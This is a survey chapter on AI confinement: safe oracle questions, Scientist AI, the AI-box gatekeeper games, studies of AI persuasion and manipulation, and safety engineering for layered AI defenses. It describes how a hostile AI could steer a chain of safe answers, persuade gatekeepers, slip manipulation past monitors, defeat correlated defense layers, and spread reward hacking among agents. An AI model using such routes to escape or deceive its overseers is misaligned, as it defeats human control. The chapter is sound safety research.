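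Preset answers prevent the AI from making arguments. Requiring the options to be equally likely makes its advice worth taking even if it is only fairly reliable, because with two such options people gain by following any AI that is right more than half the time. If they already gave one option a 90% chance, they should switch to the other only if the AI is right more than 90% of the time.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. Suppose exactly one works. If the scientist starts with the right one, the cure arrives after three years, and otherwise after six. Choosing at random therefore causes an average delay of 1.5 years. Following the AI's answer causes no delay if the AI is truthful and a three-year delay if it is hostile. More generally, if the AI is right with probability q, the average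 delay is 3(1 − q) years.

The example assumes that people devised both cures, that neither is dangerous and that tests can show which one works. Yampolskiy and Fox argued that the AI's answer can't be a trick to escape, because the solution came from a person. They also wrote that the AI's help would speed up progress "but in no way change the outcome". That claim is too strong, because a hostile answer slows progress and patients die during the extra years. The question is safe only in the sense that the worst answer causes a delay of known length. A laboratory with enough money to develop both cures at once does not need to ask the AI.

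The method becomes more valuable as the list of candidates grows. The table is for a case in which exactly one candidate works, each takes three years to test, and the scientist tests them one at a time. The AI names only the first candidate to test, and the scientist tests the rest in random order.

| Number of candidates | Average delay with no AI | Delay if the AI is truthful | Average delay if the AI is hostile |
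|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 years | 0 | 3 years |
| 4 | 4.5 years | 0 | 6 years |
| 10 | 13.5 years | 0 | 15 years |

With ten candidates, a truthful answer saves 13.5 years on average compared with having no AI, while a hostile one adds only 1.5 years. Asking the AI is therefore a very good bet, but only if the scientist asks for a single name. If the scientist asked it to rank all ten, a hostile AI could put the working cure last and delay it by 27 years.

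### How the answers add up

A question is safe if people are prepared to accept any of its possible answers, but a series of safe questions can still be dangerous. Suppose a research institute asks an AI twenty questions with two possible answers each, such as which cure to test first, which laboratory should do the work and which side project to fund. Reviewers can approve both answers to each question, but they can't examine all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If just one combination leads to disaster, a hostile AI that could foresee the result would choose it every time, while coin tosses would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing it.

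This requires the AI to predict the combined effect of 20 decisions, which may be impossible when so much else affects the result. But nobody knows how well a superintelligence could predict such effects, and an institute that relied on one would ask far more than 20 questions. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that, with strategic agents, limiting the amount of information released does not necessarily limit the harm.

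People could fix all their questions in advance, so that the AI's answers can't influence later questions. They could also reset the AI after each question, which would make a plan spread over many answers harder to carry out. Neither precaution reduces the number of possible sequences of answers. The most direct protection is to ask few questions and keep the decisions unrelated, but that limits how useful the AI can be.

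The table suggests that people can write nontrivial questions with equally likely answers that they could also work out unaided, though critics have doubted this. Scientists often have long lists of drugs or materials that they could test themselves if they had the time, and help deciding which to test first would be very useful. The odds need not be exactly equal. But the conditions exclude much of what people would most want from a superintelligence. They can't ask it for a cure nobody has thought of, because they have no list of answers to offer. They also can't safely ask whether a new AI design is safe to run. That question has two preset answers, but people may be unable to settle it without help, and a false "yes" could do far more harm than the loss of three years.

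Another objection is that users would relax the rules a little at a time. A scientist told that the second cure should come first will want to know why, and an explanation is open-ended text. Yampolskiy wanted all contact with the AI to go through simple programs that have no power to release it. Such a program can't be persuaded, but the people who run it can replace it. The public release of language models supports this objection, because companies let them write open-ended text from the start, and the commercial reasons for doing so would apply to a more capable system too.

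Yampolskiy and Fox thought expert review would reduce the risk mainly while the AI was still less capable than people. They expected that an AI smarter than its reviewers could outwit them, and they did not claim that the method would contain a superintelligence.

### Scientist AI

An oracle in a box may have goals that the box prevents it from pursuing. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an oracle could be safe if it worked like a calculator and had no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues developed a detailed proposal of this kind, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025).

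Their system would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track how uncertain their outputs are. Scientists could use the system for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if that probability is too high.

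Bengio and colleagues described agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how many actions it can take and how strongly it pursues goals. Confining a system to a box reduces the actions it can take. Scientist AI is meant not to pursue goals at all, so it would have no reason to misuse whatever influence it has.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contrasts its approach with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead propose training the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences.

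The method starts with the training data. A language model learns to continue text, and much of that text comes from people who are pursuing goals or deceiving someone, so copying the text may mean copying the goals. The proposed system would label most text as something that somebody said. If a website states that a herb cures influenza, the data record that the website made this claim. The system separately uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the herb works. When a character in a novel begs for its life, the system should treat the speech as a fact about the novel that needs explaining.

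The Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions, learns to estimate the probability of a statement given its data and prior assumptions. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the developers never reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, which can make the forecast come true. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after release, they might favor one that makes its predictions come true. Under the proposed rule, they would choose between versions using only the fixed training data. They could record the bank's failure as evidence for a later training run, but could not use it to reward the current Predictor.

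This resembles Armstrong's idea of an oracle that is indifferent to the effects of its answers. Armstrong would alter the goal of an AI that already has one, while Bengio and colleagues try to avoid creating the goal. Their rule would be hard for companies to follow, since companies usually improve a product by watching how customers respond.

### The proof and its assumptions

The 2026 paper contains a conditional proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. It defines a dangerous Predictor as one that would cause a specified harm with more than an acceptable probability, even behind a guardrail. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favors some over others. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

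probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

As an illustration, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the upper limit would be 1, which rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues argued that both the initial share of dangerous Predictors and the factor by which training increases it should be small, but the inequality does not establish this.

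They expect R to be small because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a dangerous plan succeeds only if the Predictor wrongly calls 20 particular actions safe, and it makes such a mistake 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if a single hidden goal would produce all 20, the errors are not independent, and the risk depends on how likely training is to create that goal. Bengio and colleagues answered that consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no reward for having such a goal, so one could arise only by accident. This is plausible, but it is the part of the argument that most needs experimental evidence.

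An AI's answers may also fail to reflect what it has learned. Researchers call the task of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The proposed system would explain its predictions in ordinary language and assign a probability to each statement, so that people could check whether its reasoning is consistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that this solves only part of the problem, since the system might hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

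The guarantee only compares the Predictor with the best estimate that its data and assumptions allow, and that estimate may be wrong. Even a perfectly honest Predictor may call a toxic chemical safe if the data contain no sign of its toxicity. The proof also does not cover harms from isolated mistakes or the effects of several Predictors interacting.

Since 2025, Bengio has founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on the proposal, and the 2026 paper has set out formal mathematical requirements for the Predictor and its training. The paper does not supply a finished system. For example, it states what the data-labeling step must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it.

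### From answering to acting

A system with no goals can still be part of a system that has them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and then feeding it the results of each action. The system would then be planning for a goal set by the user. The 2026 safety proof does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor or deliberate misuse of it.

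Critics made the same objection to oracle AI and expected owners to have strong reasons to make the change. Trading programs act within fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to read each answer would lose to one that did not. Armies face similar pressure when a missile defense system leaves its operator only seconds to overrule it. A dying person or a government losing a war might free a powerful AI even at great risk to everyone else.

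People can also give up control without changing the software. When doctors come to trust a program's medical advice, they may find it hard to justify a different decision, and following the program protects them from blame. Its answers then determine their decisions, even though the program still only answers questions.

The history of language models supports these critics. Companies first offered the models mainly as systems that reply to text. Because agents are more useful, companies then openly connected the models to tools and trained them to carry out long tasks.

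Bengio and colleagues allow for people modifying Scientist AI. They would put any agency a system needs into separate code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check proposed actions for harm. This could work for a developer who wants a safe agent, but someone who wants an unguarded one could leave out the check, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security around the system and legal limits on its use.

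## The human gatekeeper: role-play experiments and evidence on persuasion

An AI that cannot break out of its container might still persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the AI and has the power to release it. Vinge and Armstrong both warned of this danger, but for years the best-known evidence on whether a gatekeeper would give in came from a handful of role-play games.

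### The AI-box games

The role-play games began with an argument. People told Yudkowsky that they would refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it typed. He thought a mind well above human level could change their decision through a text-only terminal. He had no such mind to test, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself.

Yudkowsky set up private text chats, each at least two hours long, in which one person played the AI and another played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could decide in advance never to give in. Yudkowsky offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July, if the AI was still in the box at the end.

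The players in those two games agreed on only two rules, the minimum length and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterward and reported that he had already followed its rules for the AI player. The AI player may not offer real money or threaten real harm, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper may argue, refuse without reasons or drop out of character, but must keep talking and must decide without consulting friends or a committee.

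Some of these rules make escape harder than it would be in reality. A gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint from a real AI may have effectively let it out, but in the game this doesn't count as an escape. Other rules make escape easier. The AI player decides the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one and it counts as working. A real gatekeeper could wait for a laboratory to test the cure.

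The first two gatekeepers both released the AI. People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he recounts that he won the first of these, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The transcripts remain private. Under the protocol, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone who read a winning argument could decide it would not have worked on them. He has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

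Other people have played since, with mixed results. A player who goes by Tuxedage chose the two highest bidders as opponents and lost to both. One of them paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 for releasing the AI. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses. A later account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes another release. All of these results are self-reported, and players may not report every game.

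### What five games can show

Yudkowsky intended the games for people who could not imagine any words that would make them open the box. If the reports are honest, three gatekeepers opened it for an ordinary human typing messages. Even one such case would refute the claim that no human-level persuader could succeed, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive. The first two gatekeepers had believed this claim, while the later ones, in Yudkowsky's judgment, were mostly curious.

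Five games are too few to estimate reliably how often gatekeepers would fail. With three releases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%, and that assumes the five players were a random sample. They were volunteers who were already interested in the subject.

The stakes were also artificial. Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 or $20 but only one of the three played for much more. This is consistent with money making gatekeepers more determined, although five games are too few to establish it. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, and he still supported boxing. A real gatekeeper would have much stronger reasons to refuse, but might also have stronger reasons to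 agree, such as a patient who needs the AI's help or an employer who wants the profits.

Secrecy is a further problem because, without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to a tactic that a real AI could use or to one that works only in a game.

In his 2012 survey of proposals, Yampolskiy credited Yudkowsky with doing more than any other researcher to discredit the AI box, and accepted that human-level intelligence had been enough for escape in the games. In his paper on confinement, however, he called the games "unscientific" and "explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement".

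The obvious reply to Yampolskiy is that the experiments were meant as a demonstration. Yudkowsky wrote in his protocol that the players were trying to resolve a disputed question, not to play a fair game, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". This answers Yampolskiy on the original dispute, because anyone who says something can't happen has to account for even a single case of it. The results don't show that confinement always fails, since two of the five gatekeepers kept the box shut. The experiments were also private, which makes them much weaker demonstrations than public ones would have been.

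### Controlled studies of AI persuasion

Researchers can now test how persuasive real AI systems are on thousands of people, with comparison groups. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardized difference of 0.02). Results varied widely between studies, and the search ended in May 2025, so the newest model covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

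In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people and paid some of them for correct quiz answers, which gave them a reason to resist persuasion. Each persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for an assigned answer that might be right or wrong. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer humans argued for 59.9% of the time. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders.

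A later project tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows each human group's effect compared with the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

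| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

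The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt lied to.

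In the fourth experiment, each person could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Results vary with the setting, however. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison group read one-sided information cards, which are easier to beat than a skilled person. Gemini changed people's minds more often than the cards did on public policy and investments. On health products, Gemini without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference that people already had.

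Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative language in the policy conversations. It appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when they told the model to manipulate and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed. A monitor that flags manipulative phrases to protect gatekeepers could therefore miss much of the persuasion that works.

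### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

The participants in these experiments had no duty to refuse, no special training and no reason to think that the other party might be dangerous, and they stood to lose a few pounds at most. A gatekeeper would know the rule and the reason for it, and might lose their job for breaking it. A 13-point shift can move someone from mild opposition, at 45 on a 100-point scale, to mild support at 58, but a gatekeeper who starts at 2 would still be firmly opposed at 15.

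An AI's effect on people's opinions is also a poor guide to its effect on their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight of the second, and neither was statistically significant. We therefore can't use the opinion studies to estimate how likely a gatekeeper is to open the box.

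The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If gatekeepers are similar, a researcher who already half believes that the system is safe is a greater concern than a convinced skeptic. This is a guess from a very different situation, since signing a petition carries little risk and breaks no rule.

In other ways a gatekeeper is worse off than the participants were. A typical conversation in these studies lasted 15 minutes or less, while a gatekeeper may talk to the same system for months, and a single failure would be enough to release it. If each conversation carried an independent 1% chance of release, the AI would have a 63% chance of getting out within a hundred conversations. The models in the studies were also far from superintelligent.

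Long contact can help the gatekeeper too. Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, as people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. But these people had caught Claude misleading them, a warning that a gatekeeper would not get from an AI that stayed honest until the one conversation that mattered.

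### Protecting the gatekeeper

One remedy is to require the consent of several people. Yudkowsky suggested variants of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, though he had no time to run them. Suppose each of three members has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to release the AI, and they judge independently. If all three must agree, the chance of release is 0.1%. If two are enough, it is 2.8%. If any one of them can open the box alone, it is 27.1%, higher than with a single gatekeeper. A committee is therefore safer only if the equipment itself requires joint approval, because a rule that members should act together does little if each can still open the box alone.

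Independence is hard to arrange. Committee members hear the same arguments, work for the same organization and trust one another, so whatever convinces one may convince them all, and then the risk stays close to 10%. An organization could bring in members from outside the project and have some of them decide without ever talking to the AI, but those members would have to rely on colleagues' reports, which the AI may already have influenced.

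Joint approval also covers only the explicit decision to release the AI. A gatekeeper makes many smaller decisions, such as whether to run a program the AI has written, and any of them might have the same effect as release. Yudkowsky's original rules left these out, but he proposed a variant in which the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a harmful gift, with an outside judge to decide whether that had happened. To guard against such gifts, an organization would have to review ordinary outputs as carefully as requests for release, which would make the AI much slower to use.

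The builders could also give nobody the power to release the AI. If the machine has no network connection and no command that opens one, a gatekeeper who has been persuaded must find equipment and probably helpers, which leaves time to reconsider. There is some evidence that time helps: when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A compulsory waiting period might therefore help, provided that the AI could not keep talking to the gatekeeper in the meantime. But the follow-up did not measure how much persuasion fades within days, and most organizations would not be willing to wait longer than that.

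Limits on the length and speed of replies would be easier to impose. In the policy experiments, these limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a well-prepared debater. But a superintelligence might be far more persuasive in 50 words than those models could be.

Yampolskiy's plan to route all contact with the AI through simple programs would remove people from the exchange. Critics replied that such programs can be manipulated too. A program follows its instructions on every input, including inputs its programmers never considered, so an AI that found a flaw could make it do something they did not intend.

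This problem is more serious when the program must handle a wider range of inputs. If it accepts only "first" or "second", engineers can examine nearly everything it might do. If it must screen free text, there are more possible inputs than anyone could test. A language model could judge the text more sensibly, but that would again give the AI something to persuade. Automatic handling is therefore most reliable for very narrow outputs, such as answers to safe questions.

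## Safety engineering for advanced AI

Confinement can leak, the answers to a series of safe questions can add up to a dangerous plan, and gatekeepers can give in. Engineers in other fields also work with things that sometimes fail, such as the valves, alarms and operators in a chemical plant, and they have methods for making the whole plant reasonably safe. In 2011 Yampolskiy proposed a comparable discipline for AI, which he called AI safety engineering. He developed the proposal with Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

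### Why not machine ethics?

Yampolskiy and Fox argued against machine ethics, a field that tries to give machines moral principles. They complained that most papers in the field only debated which human school of ethics, such as Kant's or the utilitarians', to program into a machine, and that the field mostly considered machines no smarter than people. Because people disagree about ethics, Yampolskiy and Fox doubted that any single code could satisfy humanity as a whole.

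They thought rules would fail even if people agreed on them. Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being does not define what counts as an injury. A surgeon cuts a patient to heal them, so a robot that took the law literally could not perform surgery. A machine smarter than its makers could find readings of a rule they had missed, and would face situations they had never considered.

Some researchers suggested a "Moral Turing Test", which a machine passes if it answers moral questions as people would. Yampolskiy and Fox objected that this tests only whether the machine can predict people's judgments. A machine could predict them accurately and still act immorally.

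The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should mainly want robots, even vastly more capable ones, to obey the law, because the law would protect people's property. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that law works through the fear of punishment and the benefits of cooperation, but a superintelligence could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing people could offer. Their reply is strongest if a single AI is more powerful than the state. If many AIs of similar power need one another's cooperation, they may have reason to keep some system of law, though not necessarily one that protects people.

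Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that simple constraints on behavior "have no value" against AIs smarter than people. This goes too far, because a barrier that stops one escape in ten has some value, especially if there are other barriers behind it. Yampolskiy and Fox themselves recommended confinement as a stopgap in the same paper.

### The grand challenge

Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines that would choose to cooperate because of their own goals. Their "grand challenge" for the new field was to find a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would prove, in a way outsiders could check, that it and its next upgrade were safe.

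One reason to require proof that upgrades preserve a machine's goals is that small risks accumulate. Suppose each upgrade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goals. The chance that they survive 1,000 upgrades is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and after 5,000 upgrades it is below 1%. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades, the risk from each one can be at most about 1 in 100,000.

A machine with good goals might help keep itself safe, because it would have reason to protect those goals. Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. But a machine with bad goals would protect them just as carefully, so the goals have to be right in the first version.

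They also considered letting an AI show its source code to reviewers, something people cannot do with their brains. They warned that passing the review would make an AI more dangerous if it could fake a good disposition. Source code also reveals less about today's AI models, because their behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers learned in training.

Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged several obstacles to proof. Complex systems contain more errors, a single bug could void the guarantee, and a hardware fault could alter the program after the proof was complete. They also cited Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic implying that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. An AI that reasons within such a system may therefore be unable to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. They admitted that researchers were "unable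 to prove goal preservation formally".

Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal was mostly a wish for future research, because they had neither a definition of human-friendly values precise enough to prove anything about nor a design for a machine that would hold them. An engineer designing a bridge, by contrast, knows what load it must carry and how strong steel is. Programmers can now obtain machine-checked proofs of narrow software properties, but only after stating exactly what they want to prove. A neural network's goals are hard even to locate. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to recognize cats, in which no single part contains that goal.

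Their more practical suggestions included review boards like those for medical experiments, with the power to supervise, underfund or ban projects that might lead to AGI. They also recommended experiments on limited AI systems. These precautions are reasonable, but they aren't a method for building a safe machine.

### The engineer's methods

Established safety engineering begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. In a chemical plant, they might go through the pipes one by one and ask what would happen if the flow stopped, doubled or reversed. The list includes only the hazards somebody thinks of, and Lampson found the same limitation in his list of channels.

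A fault tree starts from one of these harms and works backward to its causes, which are joined by logic gates. At an AND gate, every cause must occur for the harm to follow, while at an OR gate any one is enough. For example, a hospital loses power if the grid fails AND its generator fails, and the generator fails if it doesn't start OR has no fuel. Suppose the grid fails on one day in 100, and the generator doesn't start one time in 50 and has no fuel one time in 100. If these events are independent, the generator fails about 3% of the time, and the hospital loses power on about one day in 3,400.

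The tree also shows what to fix. Halving the chance that the generator won't start would reduce the overall risk by about a third. Adding a second generator would reduce it much more. This is called redundancy, the use of several components where one would do.

Engineers also try to make failures harmless, which they call fail-safe design. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the emergency control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core and stop the reaction. Turchin wants a faulty AI to halt or report an error. Halting is safe for a chatbot, but not for software that is landing an aircraft.

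Removing a hazard is often better than containing it. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz stated this principle in the title of a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. A factory that stores less poison needs fewer barriers around it. Using a narrow AI program where a general one is unnecessary follows the same principle. Yampolskiy and Fox also follow it in aiming for a machine with no motivation to do harm, though nobody can yet confirm that a machine has no such motivation.

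### A fault tree for catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016) applied fault trees to superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. The harm at the top of their tree is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it can overpower humanity. They identified six conditions that must all hold for this to happen.

| For the AI to gain overwhelming power | For it to use that power to cause catastrophe |
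|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | People fail to give the AI safe goals |
| Somebody builds an AI that can start the process | The AI does not develop safe goals by itself |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals |

An AND gate joins the conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. Barrett and Baum linked parts of the tree to possible safety measures. For instance, review boards could stop a dangerous project before anyone builds the AI, and confinement could hold an AI that already exists. They use "containment" more broadly than confinement, to mean anything that keeps an AI from gaining overwhelming power, including other AIs that police it.

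Researchers disagree about what safety requires, which made it hard for Barrett and Baum to choose a gate lower in the fault tree. They considered four kinds of measure that builders could take before an AI begins to improve itself, which were giving it safe goals, making its goals stable, keeping it open to correction, and anything else that might help. If any one of these is enough for safety, the tree needs an AND gate, because all four must fail before the AI becomes unsafe. It needs an OR gate if all four are necessary, since a single failure would then make the AI unsafe. Barrett and Baum could not tell which was right, so they labeled the gate "AND/OR?".

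The choice of gate greatly changes the estimated risk. If four measures each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 with an AND gate, where all four must fail, and 34% with an OR gate, where one failure is enough. Better estimates for the individual measures would be of little use until researchers knew how the failures combine.

Their account of containment is similarly ambiguous. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but the next sentence describes a case in which both fail. If each failure has an independent 10% chance, the chance that containment fails is 19% if either failure is enough and 1% if both are required. Anyone who wanted to put numbers into the model would first have to settle which reading is meant.

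Barrett and Baum did not put numbers into their fault tree because they considered many of the values highly uncertain. The tree therefore shows how one kind of disaster could happen without estimating its probability. It leaves out catastrophes that people could cause by misusing an obedient AI, and those that an AI could cause without ever improving itself.

### Confinement on the model of a nuclear plant

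Turchin collected more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranged them in four levels, modeled on the defenses of a nuclear power plant.

| Level | Nuclear plant | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Low-enriched fuel that can't explode like a bomb | Safe goals and an architecture that limits its own growth |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger the emergency rods | Circuit breakers that stop unauthorized self-improvement |
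| Isolation | A concrete building around the reactor | A box with no internet connection |
| Emergency response | Evacuation and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

Turchin relied most on monitoring and shutdown. He wanted to keep an AI's abilities at a steady, useful level, as a reactor's operators do with a chain reaction, rather than try to contain them after they ran away. He guessed that people could manage an AI equal to about ten people working together, and that one equal to more than a thousand could break most of the defenses. He called the figure of ten an intuitive bet.

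Turchin's monitors would look for what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, when an AI that has been cooperating starts to work against its owners. Turchin reasoned that an AI can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to hide them, so the decision should be visible for a moment. This works only if people can read the AI's thoughts, and he noted that the internal processes of most neural networks were opaque. An AI might also pick up secretive habits in training without making a distinct decision that a monitor could catch.

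Turchin also suggests using the most powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, people can ask 1,000 questions with about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. They might use one question to get a design for a narrow program that could do the rest of the work.

He calculated that four layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10,000 times. Even thirty measures that each fail 90% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of all failing. Both results hold only if the measures fail independently.

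Turchin attributed the fact that no nuclear plant has ever exploded like a bomb to layered defenses. But much of the reason is that low-enriched fuel can't produce such an explosion, and no known property of AI offers a similar guarantee. At Chernobyl, his main example of missing layers, safety measures also did harm. The tips of the emergency rods briefly strengthened the reaction, and the accident happened during a safety test.

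The comparison with a nuclear plant is weakest after containment fails. Radioactive contamination decreases with time and distance, but an escaped AI could gain resources and grow stronger, as Turchin acknowledged. His scheme would also miss slow harm that involves no treacherous turn for a monitor to detect. He cites a story by the novelist Stanisław Lem in which an AI changes the recipe for toothpaste to lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems.

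A full version of the system might take thousands of people working for years and cost billions of dollars, and Turchin thought a very well isolated AI would be useful for little except abstract mathematics. He concluded that layered confinement could help with an AI at about the human level and might keep it from becoming superintelligent, but he did not expect the layers to contain a superintelligence.

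### When the layers fail together

Suppose a system has three layers of protection, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01³).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have the same cause, such as a power cut that disables all three layers. This cause occurs once in 1,000 demands (0.1 × 0.01), while the remaining failures coincide less than once in a million demands (0.009³). The layers therefore fail together about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often as in the first calculation, and a fourth layer on the same power supply would not help.

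When a single cause defeats several layers of protection, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They guard against it by making the layers different, with separate power supplies, parts from different manufacturers and staff who don't share an office. An adversary that studies all the layers is harder to guard against, because it can itself cause them all to fail.

Suppose there are three layers of defense, each layer fails on 1% of inputs, and only one input in a million gets past all three. A random fault would need about a million tries to hit such an input. An adversary that understands the layers can work out which inputs get through and use one on its first try. The one-in-a-million figure measures the share of inputs that get through, so it gives little idea of how likely the adversary is to succeed. Turchin raised this objection himself, writing that an agent with enough "optimization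 power" could pass every stage or find a way around them all.

Defenders can keep the details of the layers secret and limit the number of attempts. An AI that knows nothing about the layers and makes 1,000 random attempts has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the gap. Secrecy helps less if the AI can infer what the layers are.

AI systems that check one another can also fail for the same reason. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading AI models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

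In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If two agents each cheated 2% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.04% of cases. If the second cheats 44% of the time once the first has cheated, both cheat in about 0.9% of cases, or 22 times as often. Vaid's agents could see one another's work, so a developer could avoid this cause of joint cheating by having the monitor work separately, although a monitor that is a copy of the agent would still share its training.

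### Safety cases and outside auditors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, rather than the regulator, has the burden of proof on whether a platform is safe.

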